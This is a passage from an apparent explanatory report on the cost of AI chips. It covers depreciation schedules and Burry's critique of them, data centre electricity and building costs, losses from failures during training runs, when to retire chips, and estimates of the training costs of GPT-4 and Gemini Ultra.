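Depreciation leaves out the return that lenders and shareholders require. The last column includes it and shows the level yearly payment that would repay $40,000 at 10%, as with a mortgage. The return adds about a fifth to the three-year figure and more than a third to the six-year figure. Company accounts record interest on debt on a separate line and omit the shareholders' required return.

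These figures are also averages over the chip's life. The chip's user cost in its first year is $2.15 an hour, so an outsider who priced a training run on new chips at the $0.90 charge from a company's books would count less than half of that cost.

The gap comes mostly from timing. The table compares a six-year schedule with the example's 30% yearly loss of market value.

| Year | Charge in the accounts | Loss of market value | Book value at year end | Market value at year end |
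|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6,667 | $12,000 | $33,333 | $28,000 |
| 2 | $6,667 | $8,400 | $26,667 | $19,600 |
| 3 | $6,667 | $5,880 | $20,000 | $13,720 |
| 4 | $6,667 | $4,116 | $13,333 | $9,604 |
| 5 | $6,667 | $2,881 | $6,667 | $6,723 |
| 6 | $6,667 | $2,017 | $0 | $4,706 |

The accounts record too little depreciation in the first two years and too much from the third year on. Book value exceeds market value by the most, about $7,000, at the end of year two, and the two are almost equal at the end of year five. A three-year schedule has the opposite fault, since book value falls to zero after three years, when the chip would still sell for $13,720.

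Zeoli finds the same pattern in the income from an H100 bought for $40,000 in the second half of 2023. The chip was rented for 70% of the hours at the market rates of the time, and earned $32,500 after running costs in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third. Zeoli assumes about $12,000 a year after that. The flat charge equals 21% of the first year's income and 56% of the last year's. H100 rents have since fallen far below their 2023 peak, so the income from chips bought later should decline less steeply.

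Another standard method, sum-of-the-years'-digits, would fit better. For a six-year life, the digits 6 through 1 add up to 21, so the company charges 6/21 of the cost in the first year, 5/21 in the second and so on. The H100's annual charge would fall from about $11,400 to $1,900. Zeoli finds that nobody in the industry uses this method. Car rental companies, by contrast, set depreciation from used-car prices and revise it every quarter. Hertz took a $245 million charge in late 2023 when the resale value of its electric cars fell.

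The timing errors would roughly cancel out in a company with equal numbers of chips of every age. In a growing fleet, most chips are in their early years, when straight-line depreciation is too low. Zeoli calculates that it takes 40% of a fleet's income after running costs if the fleet stays the same size, 31% if it grows by 50% a year and 29% if it grows by 75%. Under the sum-of-the-years'-digits method, the figure stays at 40% to 41%. Roughly ten points of profit margin therefore depend on continued growth, even if every chip lasts exactly six years.

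### Burry's $176 billion

In November 2025, Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, called stretching useful lives "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". Fortune (2025) reports his estimate that big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. That would inflate reported profits by 26.9% at Oracle and 20.8% at Meta.

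The estimate assumes that AI chips have useful lives of two to three years, which Burry considers the real replacement cycle, rather than the four to six years used in company accounts (National Law Review). His reason is that Nvidia releases new chips every 12 to 18 months (Duprey, 2026, *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*).

Friedman, a newsletter writer, assumed that the largest cloud companies would spend more than $600 billion on GPU hardware over a few years and that the hardware's true life was three years instead of six. From this he estimated that depreciation was understated by $50 billion to $60 billion a year, or $150 billion to $180 billion over the period.

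A simpler calculation gives the same result. If companies buy $176 billion of chips at the start of each year from 2026 to 2028, total depreciation over the three years is $176 billion with six-year lives and $352 billion with three-year lives. The difference of $176 billion matches Burry's figure. Actual spending is probably higher. Zeoli puts the four largest buyers' planned capital spending for 2026 at about $670 billion. If they spent half that amount on chips and servers each year, the same assumptions would give a depreciation shortfall of $335 billion.

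Burry's estimate depends much more on his assumption of a three-year life with no resale value than on the amount spent. The next table keeps the $176 billion of yearly purchases but replaces that assumption with the range of market losses estimated in the previous section.

| Measure of the true cost | Total cost, 2026 to 2028 | Missing from six-year accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Market value falls 20% a year | $184 billion | $8 billion |
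| Market value falls 30% a year | $258 billion | $82 billion |
| Market value falls 35% a year | $291 billion | $115 billion |
| Three-year straight line | $352 billion | $176 billion |

On this evidence, Burry is right that company accounts understate the cost of AI chips, but he probably overestimates by how much. If chips lose 30% of their value each year, the understatement would be a bit less than half of what he estimated. It would be smaller for a company such as Meta, which already depreciates its chips over less than six years.

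An accusation of fraud is also hard to justify. Amazon and Meta publish the useful lives they assume and the dollar effect of each change, so any investor who disagrees can redo the calculation. Assuming a longer life also postpones depreciation without reducing the total, so companies that record too little depreciation in 2026 will record more later, when they may have less revenue from those chips to cover it.

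### Older chips move to easier work

Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate their chips over four to six years because the chips last and stay in use that long. SiliconANGLE supports this, arguing that chips move to less demanding work as they age. It allows two years each for training, answering users' requests and batch jobs. It discloses that many of the companies it covers are sponsors, but it still expected the large cloud companies to settle on five years instead of six.

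The shortage of buyers for used chips matters less for this argument than for resale prices, because a large company can move a chip between its own jobs without selling it. According to a note by the research firm Alpine Macro, cited by Ma, Google still runs seven- and eight-year-old TPUs at full capacity. Alpine Macro adds that new software can make an A100 two to three times as fast as it originally was, and that Chinese demand helps support older chips. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a similar point about software in November 2026.

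Retirement dates also support long physical lives. Google's cloud withdrew its last P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after the chip's launch by Zeoli's count. The large clouds retired an older chip, the K80, about seven years after its launch. These ages run from launch, so a P100 that Google bought two years later would have served for seven years.

None of this shows that the yearly charges are right. Rajgopal argues that an old chip that still works doesn't prove that its owner spread the cost correctly or that the investment paid off.

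How much a company must spend to stay competitive is a separate question from how long its chips last. Fortune (2026) reports the investment manager Chris Brightman's view that buying GPUs is more like restocking a supermarket than building a factory. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told shareholders that the company's chips and servers last five to six years. Both could be right, because Amazon might need to buy new chips every two years to keep its customers while its old ones continue to earn money.

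### Customers have signed long contracts

A customer who has agreed to pay for five years protects the chips' owner from falling rents during that time. Oracle had $638 billion of contracted future revenue at the end of May 2026. It expected to earn 12% of this within a year, 34% over the next two years and 34% over the two years after that. Microsoft reported $678 billion of comparable commitments, although these include ordinary software subscriptions.

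These totals are weaker evidence than they look. Oracle says some of its large contracts require heavy new investment in data centres, so part of the money will pay for chips it has not yet bought. A contract also protects the owner only while the customer can pay. Oracle warns that if important customers fail to meet their obligations, it may have to check whether it can still recover the cost of its equipment.

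Contract length also matters. CoreWeave's newest borrowing is backed by contracts that average about three years, while its accounts assume that chips last six. In the example, a chip coming off a three-year contract has a book value of $20,000 and a market value of $13,720, and its owner has to earn the difference from whoever rents it next.

### Old chips earned good rents in 2026

The rise in rents on A100s and H100s during 2026 is the strongest evidence against Burry's estimate of two to three years. Duprey reports that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in August that cloud companies were using all of their Nvidia computing capacity, and that she expected supply to limit sales until at least the end of Nvidia's 2028 financial year. Nvidia has an interest in saying so because it sells the chips, but Silicon Data's and Ornn's prices also suggest strong demand.

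Duprey still doesn't think rents settle the accounting dispute, because Nvidia's next generation of chips, Vera Rubin, could end the shortage and weaken demand for older ones. Burry's argument is also compatible with old chips keeping some commercial value.

Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines* reports a broader test by the analyst Azeem Azhar. In the first quarter of 2026, AI computing outside China brought in $25 billion of revenue, against $21 billion of recorded depreciation. The comparison leaves out financing costs, and Azhar calls the margin for error narrow.

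The comparison also assumes that the useful lives companies chose are right, which is what Burry questions, because the $21 billion of depreciation depends on them. If most of that depreciation came from chips less than three years old on six-year schedules, three-year lives would raise it to nearly $42 billion, far more than the revenue. Azhar's figures show that the industry can cover the depreciation it reports, but not whether it reports enough.

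### What would settle the dispute?

Write-downs are the most obvious sign, but US rules allow a chip to lose a lot of value before requiring one. As Rajgopal explains, a company compares an asset's book value with the total cash it expects from using and eventually selling it, without discounting later years. If the total is less than the book value, the company reduces the book value to fair value, roughly what a buyer would pay.

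After two years on a six-year schedule, the $40,000 chip has a book value of $26,667. If the owner expects it to earn $7,000 a year for four more years, the total of $28,000 exceeds the book value, so there is no write-down, even though those earnings are worth only $22,190 when discounted at 10%. If the forecast drops to $6,500 a year, the total of $26,000 is below the book value and the chip fails the test. The owner has to cut the book value to about $20,600 and report a loss of about $6,060. A small change in the forecast therefore produces a large, sudden charge. Companies usually apply the test to groups of equipment, so profitable new chips can prevent a write-down of unprofitable old ones.

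The lack of write-downs so far is therefore weak evidence for either side. Oracle reports no significant write-downs of property in its last three financial years, and the $610 million that Amazon recorded in the last quarter of 2025 was mainly for physical stores. International accounting rules use discounted cash flows, so a company that follows them would have to write down its assets earlier.

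Further cuts to useful lives would be better evidence for Burry, particularly if a company applied Amazon's five-year life to its whole fleet or went down to four years. The cost of such a cut is rising because depreciation is growing faster than sales. According to Hudson Labs, depreciation at Amazon's cloud business rose from 15% of sales in the first quarter of 2025 to 19% a year later.

Contract renewals would be more informative, because they show what customers pay for chips in the years in dispute. On a six-year schedule, the $40,000 chip needs to earn about $1.30 per rented hour to avoid an accounting loss, which covers $0.90 of depreciation and about $0.40 of running costs. The typical one-year H100 contract fell to a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025. If customers renew four- and five-year-old H100s above $1.30, the longer lives will have been reasonable. If renewals fall well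 below that while the chips still run, the accounts will have charged too little depreciation in the early years. Owners would have to publish rents by chip age for this test, because an average rent mixes new contracts with old ones. Rajgopal wants investors to have enough information to run such checks themselves, and had to estimate Meta's chip fleet from public data to attempt one.

Evidence from retirement dates will take longest to arrive. An H100 bought in early 2024 reaches the end of a six-year schedule in early 2030, so nobody can confirm that life before then, though early retirements could disprove it sooner. In the example, an owner who sold the chip after four years would get $9,604 for a chip still on the books at $13,333. A large company that did this with thousands of chips would have to report the loss, unless it had already shortened the useful life it assumed for them.

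## How much do electricity, buildings and idle time add?

Depreciation and the required return make up most of the cost of a chip-hour, and an owner pays both whether or not the chip is busy. The rest is electricity, a building with power and cooling, repairs and staff. In a large training run, the hours when chips do no useful work can cost more than the electricity.

### The electricity formula

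Four numbers give the cost of a chip's electricity:

electricity cost per chip-hour = rated power × average share of rated power × overhead × price per kilowatt-hour

Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at 10.2 kilowatts (kW), or 1.275 kW per chip, which includes the server's ordinary processors, memory and fans. Real servers draw less. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports that one at Brookhaven National Laboratory drew a median of 7.92 kW while training a language model and never exceeded 8.48 kW, even in a stress test. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) adds data from training on many linked servers and finds that even heavy training used no more than 76% of rated power on average.

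The overhead covers cooling and losses in power distribution. Engineers measure it as power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is all the electricity a data centre uses divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. Cottier and colleagues assume a PUE of 1.1 for hyperscalers and 1.25 for other operators. At 1.25 and 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for one H100 costs

1.275 kW × 0.76 × 1.25 × $0.08 = $0.097 an hour

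or about 10 cents. A hyperscaler's lower overhead reduces this to 8.5 cents.

Outsiders without measurements often multiply chip-hours by the rated power, which here gives about 13 cents, a third too much. Counting only the chip's own power gives too low a figure. For Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, Epoch AI estimates that a server needs 1.53 times the power of its GPUs, that switches and other equipment multiply this by 1.14, and that cooling and losses multiply it by another 1.4 at peak load. The GPUs therefore account for only 41% of the site's peak power. The peak multiplier of 1.4 determines the size of the grid connection, but the electricity bill depends on the yearly average, which is lower.

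Even a large error in the electricity price has little effect on the total cost. Doubling the price would add about 10 cents to a chip-hour whose user cost is around $2.

### The yearly cost of a one-gigawatt data centre

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimated that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. Servers account for 60% of the total cost of ownership, which includes capital, electricity, building, staff and repairs. The estimate assumes a hypothetical site that a US hyperscaler owns, fills with 72-GPU racks and powers from the grid.

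Epoch AI's notes on the model give a total of $8.5 billion a year. The model turns up-front costs into equal yearly payments, using the average cost of capital in the computer services industry. The yearly payment is 24% of the purchase price for servers and networking, and 13% for the building and its equipment. At a 10% cost of capital, those percentages would imply a life of a little under six years for the servers and about 15 for the building.

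The model also assumes a PUE of 1.14, electricity at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and average power use at 71% of capacity, which gives an electricity bill of about $0.6 billion. In the next table, the split between networking and the building is approximate because it is calculated from the published totals and the two percentages. The last column assumes 500,000 chips. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, ran about 100,000 of these chips on just over 200 megawatts.

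| Part of the cost | Per year | Share | Per available chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | $5.1 billion | 60% | $1.16 |
| Networking | $0.7 billion | 8% | $0.16 |
| Building, power and cooling equipment | $1.8 billion | 21% | $0.41 |
| Electricity | $0.6 billion | 7% | $0.14 |
| Repairs, staff, taxes and water | $0.3 billion | 4% | $0.07 |
| Total | $8.5 billion | 100% | $1.94 |

The building costs three times as much as the electricity, and most of that money pays for equipment rather than the structure. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, on Investing.com, reports the broker Bernstein's estimate that mechanical and electrical systems account for close to a third of the up-front cost of a data center. Generators and turbines account for about 6%, transformers 5%, backup power supplies 4% and cooling 4%.

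Estimates of upkeep vary more, but the amounts are small. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Zhuang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) assumes that maintenance costs 3% of a chip's price each year, which is about 14 cents an hour for a $40,000 chip. Epoch AI allows half of that for repairs, staff, taxes and water together.

The assumed life of the servers has a much larger effect. In Epoch AI's model, the yearly cost is about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven, a difference ten times the electricity bill. The total also assumes that the servers' cost is spread evenly over their life. In the earlier break-even example, the rack's first-year user cost was 40% of its price rather than 24%.

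Published costs per gigawatt can use different measures of power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives $44 billion per gigawatt of server power and about $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power. The $38 billion figure is per gigawatt of all computing equipment, including switches. Dividing $44 billion by the 1.14 overhead for switches gives $38.6 billion, and dividing that by the peak overhead of 1.4 gives $27.6 billion. The three figures therefore imply roughly the same cost for a given data centre.

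### Paying for hours that produce nothing

An idle chip costs almost as much as a busy one. The server at Brookhaven drew 1.86 kW when idle, so leaving an H100 unused saves about 8 cents an hour in electricity, while the chip keeps losing value and its financiers still require a return. The cost of useful work is therefore

cost per useful hour = cost per available hour ÷ share of hours that produce useful work

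The calculation should adjust for utilisation only once. Zhuang and colleagues divide depreciation by utilisation in one formula and suggest dividing the whole hourly cost by utilisation in another. This doesn't affect their results because they set utilisation to 100%, but using 70% in both formulas would turn $1.00 of depreciation into $2.04 instead of $1.43.

Chips can also spend time on work that is later lost. A large training run periodically saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. When a machine fails, the run usually stops, the operators or their software replace the machine, and training resumes from the last checkpoint. Any work done since that checkpoint is lost.

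The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes these losses in unusual detail. The main training run for Beam took 21.9 days on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Only 77.0% of that time went into steps that contributed to the final model. The share is about 83% if we exclude the 1.7 days when Reflection used the cluster for other purposes.

The run restarted 103 times. Training typically resumed within ten minutes, but the chips then needed another 50 minutes to get back to 95% of their normal speed, and 19 times the run crashed again before they got there. As a result, the chips averaged 18% of their top speed during training steps, compared with 21% when running steadily. Reflection also used only 64 of the 72 chips in each rack for the run and kept the others as spares.

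The next table applies these losses to chips that cost $3.00 an hour, about the break-even rent for a rack of this generation.

| Losses counted | Useful share | Cost per useful hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $3.00 |
| Crashes, restarts and lost work | 83% | $3.59 |
| Also slow running after restarts | 72% | $4.19 |
| Also spare chips, if they sat idle | 64% | $4.72 |

Crashes and their after-effects add $1.19 an hour, several times the cost of electricity. The last row is an upper limit, because Reflection ran less important jobs on the spare chips.

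Better engineering recovers much of the loss. Reflection relaunched the run for its final fifth with fixes such as faster detection of faulty hardware, and the useful share of time rose from 73.2% to 92.3%. If the 1.7 days of other work all came before the relaunch, the fixes account for only part of that increase.

Other companies report smaller losses on larger clusters. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that more than 90% of Meta's time training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s was effective, and that ByteDance reached 97% over three months on 9,600 GPUs. Companies may define effective time differently, so these shares aren't strictly comparable.

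Keeping losses low becomes harder as clusters grow. Meta's run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 30 minutes. If such a cluster needed an hour to return to full speed after each failure, as Reflection's did, it would usually fail again before reaching full speed. Developers of the largest models therefore need ways to keep most of the cluster working while they replace the faulty part.

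These losses also affect estimates of chip-hours from FLOP. Beam's training averaged about 15% of the cluster's theoretical maximum speed over the time Reflection devoted to it. Assuming a third of maximum speed, as in the GPT-4 calculation, would give less than half the chip-hours Reflection used.

### Why the cheapest hour may not give the cheapest result

Suppose one provider rents an H100 for $1.87 an hour, but its machines fail so often that only 60% of the hours produce lasting progress. Another charges $2.60, and 92% of its hours are useful. The first costs $3.12 per useful hour and the second $2.83.

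How a customer uses the chips can matter more than the rate. Latif and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice on the same server. Processing 512 images at a time, the server drew 4.68 kW and took nearly 27 hours. Processing 4,096 at a time, it drew 6.26 kW and finished in just over five hours. The slower run used four times as much energy, and the extra electricity would cost about $7 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. It also took 172 more chip-hours, which come to about $370 at a user cost of $2.15 per chip-hour.

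### When should an owner switch an old chip off?

An owner should keep an old chip running as long as it earns more than it costs to run. Whelan (2002), in *Computers, Obsolescence, and Productivity*, built this rule into a model of business computers. In simpler models, firms never retire a machine that still works, because it can always earn a little. Whelan added a yearly support cost, a fixed percentage of the machine's original price, which the firm pays for as long as it uses the machine. As new machines improve, the old one earns less, and the firm retires it when its earnings no longer cover the support cost.

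If a chip earns E an hour when new, its earnings fall by a fraction f each year, and it costs m an hour to run, the owner switches it off after T years, when

E × (1 − f)^T = m, or T = ln(E/m) ÷ −ln(1 − f)

The table applies this to a chip that earns $3.00 an hour when new. The running cost of $0.20 is about what Epoch AI's model implies for an owner with its own building, and the $0.40 is Zeoli's estimate for an A100 in rented space.

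| Yearly fall in earnings | Retirement age, running cost $0.20 | Retirement age, running cost $0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12 years | 9 years |
| 30% | 8 years | 6 years |
| 40% | 5 years | 4 years |

The large clouds have retired chips seven to nine years after launch, which is within this range. An owner who rents space should retire a chip earlier than one who owns the building, because removing the chip saves rent. Expensive electricity also shortens a chip's life slightly. If earnings fall by 20% a year, adding 10 cents to the $0.40 running cost brings retirement forward by about a year.

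Whelan's full version also requires a machine's earnings over its life to repay its price plus a return, so the retirement age depends on the support cost. Whelan estimated annual support costs of 17% of the purchase price for mainframes and 5% for storage devices. With a return of about 10% and earnings that fall by 26% a year, a machine with the mainframe's support cost would retire after about five years. In Epoch AI's model, running costs are about 4% of the price of servers and networking a year, which would imply retirement after nearly nine years. Whelan's support cost is broader because it also covers software, training and technical staff.

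In this model, a machine that works perfectly can still lose value quickly because its owner expects to retire it. IBM's maintenance contracts covered wear on its mainframes, yet in official US figures mainframes lost 30% of their value a year, even after allowing for improvements in new models. Whelan attributed this loss to owners' expectation that they would retire the machines. The yearly percentage loss grows as retirement approaches, as it does on the A100 price curve that Cao and colleagues fitted.

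Whelan assumed that a retired machine is worth nothing. If an owner could sell an old chip for $2,000, keeping it for another year would cost $800, or about 9 cents an hour, made up of $200 in forgone return at 10% and $600 in lost value at 30%. The owner would therefore do better to sell before the chip's earnings fall to its running cost.

### How a power shortage makes chips obsolete sooner

The rule changes if the owner has new chips available but no spare electricity, as Princeton CITP describes. The owner should then replace old chips when the extra rent from new chips running on the same power exceeds the user cost of the new chips.

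The next table compares one megawatt of H100s with one megawatt of Blackwell chips in 72-GPU racks, each including its share of switches. It uses Ornn's rents for 7 September 2026, which were $3.28 for the H100 and $6.75 for the B200. The B200 stands in for the similar chip in the racks. The other assumptions are that customers pay for 85% of the hours and that each Blackwell chip costs $41,700, including its share of the rack.

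| One megawatt for one year | H100 | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Power per chip, with switches | 1.45 kW | 2.0 kW |
| Number of chips | 688 | 500 |
| Peak speed (million trillion operations a second) | 0.68 | 1.13 |
| Rent | $16.8 million | $25.1 million |
| Electricity | $0.6 million | $0.6 million |
| First-year user cost of buying the chips | already bought | $8.3 million |
| Left over | $16.2 million | $16.2 million |

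The newer chips do 65% more arithmetic with the same power and earn 50% more rent, almost exactly enough to pay for them. At these prices, an H100 has to earn about $3.28 an hour to justify its share of the power. If power were plentiful, it would have to earn only its running cost of $0.20 to $0.40 an hour.

The power shortage accounts for the whole difference. In Epoch AI's model, a megawatt of building and power equipment costs about $1.8 million a year. An owner who could get another megawatt at that price would keep the H100s running and put the new chips in the extra space, so owners have to choose between the two only if they can't get more power.

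Whether replacement is worthwhile depends on rents. At October 2025 contract prices of $1.70 for the H100 and roughly $3.60 for the newer chip, switching would add only $4.7 million a year in rent, less than the $8.3 million user cost. Higher rents favour replacement, but rents are usually high when new chips are hard to buy. Chips that do more work per watt would also make it harder to justify keeping the H100.

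The choice also depends on the resale price. If the owner could sell the H100s for $18,500 each, keeping them would have a user cost of about $5 million a year. That would make replacement the better choice, provided the owner could find a buyer with spare power.

Replacing the chips could also mean closing an older hall to rebuild it. Each new 72-GPU rack needs about 140 kW and liquid cooling, whereas the Brookhaven racks supply 70 kW to five H100 servers. A three-month closure would lose about $4 million in H100 rent per megawatt, half of the new chips' first-year user cost.

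Phillips-Robins and colleagues model a 100-megawatt US data centre and estimate that opening a year late for lack of power would reduce its value by $543 million, while doubling the price of electricity for its whole life would reduce it by $441 million. The estimates are based on an initial rent of $10 per chip-hour, which is close to CoreWeave's list price and well above most contract prices. A year's delay costs about 5% of the site's value, which is roughly $10 billion in the model. If lower rents reduced that value below about $8 billion, doubling the electricity price would cost more than the delay.

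Owners can also run more chips on their existing power connection. Brookhaven's racks allow for servers that draw their full rated power, plus a safety margin. Latif and colleagues calculate that each rack could take a sixth server and still keep the intended margin, because servers draw much less than their rated power in practice. That would be 20% more chips on the same supply, without retiring any.

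## How much did past training runs cost under each measure?

Most published estimates of the cost of training leading models come from Cottier and colleagues or from figures they helped produce. Their $40 million estimate for GPT-4 depends on the price of the hardware, how fast it loses value and the electricity it uses.

### From the price of a chip to the cost of a run

The calculation starts with the acquisition cost per chip. In 2020 a new A100, the type of chip that trained GPT-4, cost $15,000. In a finished server of eight, each chip cost 1.66 times as much, because the price included the rest of the server and the seller's markup. (Where Cottier and colleagues know only the price of the bare chip, they multiply by 1.64, the average for three older Nvidia chips.) They assume that networking between servers makes up 19% of the cost of a cluster, so they multiply by another 1.23. This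 brings the installed cost of an A100 to about $30,600, so $800 million buys about 26,000 of them.

The next step is to find what the hardware was worth when training began:

start value = acquisition cost ÷ 10^(0.14 × years since the chip became available)

The 0.14 comes from an estimate that computing speed per dollar grows by a factor of 10^0.14, or 1.38, each year. A chip that loses value at the same pace keeps 1/1.38, or 72%, of its value after a year. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. If the run took 95 days, it started about 21 months after the first A100 deliveries. Under the formula, the hardware's value had fallen 43% by then, from $800 million to $457 million.

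The third step charges the run for the value that the chips lost while it lasted:

value used up = start value per chip × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

Dividing chip-hours by 8,760, the number of hours in a year, converts them to chip-years. For GPT-4, the cost before electricity is $457 million × 95/365 × 0.32, or about $38 million. Adding a few million dollars for electricity brings the total to roughly $40 million.

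The 0.32 is the same rate of loss as the 28% a year in the second step. A chip loses slightly less value each day because there is less left to lose, so a chip that loses 28% over a year starts out losing value at a pace of 32% a year. Using that initial pace for a whole 95-day run overstates the loss by about 4%, which is negligible here. This shortcut lets Cottier and colleagues price a run when they know its chip-hours but not its length or the number of chips.

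Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) used an earlier method that spread the price of the GPU alone, without servers or networking, evenly over two years. This gives $0.86 an hour for an A100, or about $51 million for GPT-4. The result is close to the later estimate only because two errors offset each other. The method left out about half of the hardware's price but wrote off the rest much faster.

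Cottier and colleagues also price each run at cloud rental rates, using the most likely provider's rates from around the time of the run. They use Microsoft's prices for OpenAI's models and Google's prices for Google's own. They use the rate for a three-year commitment even if the developer would have signed a shorter one, because the quotes they requested from cloud companies were often well below list prices. On average, the cloud estimates are about twice as high as the amortised ones.

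### The missing return

The third step multiplies the chips' value by the rate at which they lose value. This is the user cost formula, c = P(r + d), with the required return r set to zero. Cottier and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out interest on loans used to buy the hardware. They also leave out the return shareholders would expect and the costs of the data centre building, its staff and its maintenance.

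A required return of 10% a year raises the annual capital charge from 32% to 42% of the hardware's value, an increase of nearly a third. For GPT-4, 10% a year on $457 million for 95 days is about $12 million, which brings the total to about $52 million. Every amortised estimate that assumes the same annual loss of value would rise by roughly the same proportion, so the correction hardly affects comparisons between models, but it matters when comparing an amortised estimate with a rental bill.

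### GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra

Gemini Ultra is the largest model Google announced in December 2023. The cloud figures in the table come from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, which Epoch AI helped prepare.

| Measure | GPT-4 | Gemini Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of value plus electricity | $40 million | $30 million |
| The same with a 10% return | about $52 million | about $39 million |
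| Cloud price, three-year commitment | $78 million | $191 million |
| Acquisition cost | $800 million | roughly $600 million |

The $600 million figure for Gemini Ultra is only a rough guide, because it comes from running the formula backwards and assumes that training took 100 days on two-year-old chips.

OpenAI rented its computing from Microsoft, so the table's two figures for GPT-4 apply to different companies. Microsoft owned the machines, which lost about $38 million of their value. OpenAI paid rent that was probably closer to the $78 million, though nobody outside the two companies knows what discount it received. Google owned its chips and trained its own model on them.

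Which of the two models cost more also depends on the measure. GPT-4 cost a third more than Gemini Ultra when counting electricity and the hardware's loss of value, but less than half as much at cloud prices.

### Why Google's own chips widen the gap

The cloud price is about twice the amortised cost for GPT-4 and more than six times for Gemini Ultra. Google trained Gemini on its own TPUs, which it rents out but does not sell, so they have no purchase price. Cottier and colleagues estimate one by taking the geometric mean of two figures: Google's manufacturing cost, inferred from Nvidia's, and the estimated price of a GPU with the same performance. For the fourth-generation TPU, these are about $2,200 and about $12,100, which gives a price of about $5,200.

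The low estimate of what a TPU cost Google, $2,200, leaves out the cost of designing the chip, and the high estimate, $12,100, includes Nvidia's profit margin. Gemini Ultra's amortised cost would be about $14 million at the low price and about $68 million at the high one. Even $68 million is little more than a third of the cloud price, so uncertainty about the chip's price explains only part of the gap.

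The rest comes from other things that rent covers, such as profit, selling costs, idle hours and, for Google, chip design. A company that buys Nvidia's chips pays for design and Nvidia's profit in the purchase price, so its amortised estimate includes both. Google designs its own chips and counts the design costs in its research budget, so an estimate based mainly on manufacturing costs leaves them out.

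The $191 million also overstates the rent Google gave up, because renting out tens of thousands of extra chips would have lowered the rental price. A figure between $39 million and $191 million is defensible, and the public evidence does not narrow the range much further.

### How large are the errors?

Cottier and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in each input and simulated its combined effect. Their 90% intervals are wide:

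| Estimate | Interval, as a multiple of the estimate | Applied to |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition cost, GPUs | 0.5 to 2 | GPT-4: $400 million to $1.6 billion |
| Amortised cost, GPUs | 0.3 to 4 | GPT-4: $12 million to $160 million |
| Acquisition cost, TPUs | 0.2 to 4 | Gemini Ultra: $120 million to $2.4 billion |
| Amortised cost, TPUs | 0.2 to 5 | Gemini Ultra: $6 million to $150 million |

The largest sources of error are the number of chip-hours, which could be wrong by a factor of three, and the price of a chip, which could be wrong by a factor of two for GPUs and four for TPUs. GPT-4's cloud price of $78 million is well inside the interval for its amortised cost, but Gemini Ultra's $191 million is outside its interval.

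The assumed depreciation rate affects amortised cost less than one might expect. Cottier and colleagues recalculated all their amortised estimates with other rates. The table shows their average result and the result of the same test for GPT-4's hardware, calculated as above.

| Yearly loss of value | GPT-4's hardware at the start | Value used up by the run | Average change, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
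| 21% | $536 million | $32 million | −15% |
| 28% (their main estimate) | $457 million | $38 million | |
| 34% | $389 million | $42 million | +10% |
| 50% | $240 million | $43 million | +30% |

A faster loss of value adds little to the cost because, as with the older chips in the $40,000 example, the hardware was already worth less when the run began. The rates from 21% to 34% cover almost all of the 20% to 35% range that fits the evidence on chip prices, so choosing a different rate within that range would change GPT-4's cost by only a few million dollars. For a run on brand-new chips, the cost would rise almost in proportion to the rate.

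Changing the assumed dates matters even less. When Cottier and colleagues tried longer and shorter gaps between a chip's launch and the start of training, their estimates fell by 4% or rose by 10% on average.

These tests all assume that chips lose value at a steady rate from launch, which is the weakest part of the method. In the study's price data, a new A100 still sold for $12,500 in 2022, only 17% less than in 2020, while the formula had already cut the value of GPT-4's machines by 43%. New H100 prices held up similarly. A used chip sells for less than a new one, but probably not that much less during a shortage.

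If GPT-4's hardware had been worth 83% of its original price when training began, it would have lost $56 million in value during the run at the same yearly rate of depreciation. But a chip whose price is falling that slowly also loses less during the run. At 9% a year, about how fast the A100's price fell between 2020 and 2022, the loss would have been $16 million, and a 10% return would have added $17 million. Actual resale prices at the start and end of the run would make these assumptions unnecessary, but nobody has published them for GPT-4's cluster.

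### Two runs with known costs

Developers rarely publish both how much compute a training run used and what they paid for it. Cottier and colleagues found two runs with both figures published, and both runs were much smaller than GPT-4's.

BLOOM, an open model from an international research project, used 1.16 million A100-hours. The project's computing grant was worth €3 million, including experiments and smaller models. The final run used 37% of the project's energy, so its share of the grant was about $1.2 million. This is closer to the amortised estimate of $0.8 million to $0.9 million than to the cloud estimate of $2.0 million. Including a 10% return raises the amortised estimate to between $1.0 million and $1.2 million, very close to the grant share.

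This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the developers also put the whole project at the equivalent of $2 million to $5 million of cloud computing. The final run's 37% share would then be $0.7 million to $1.9 million, a range that includes the amortised estimate and very nearly includes the cloud estimate.

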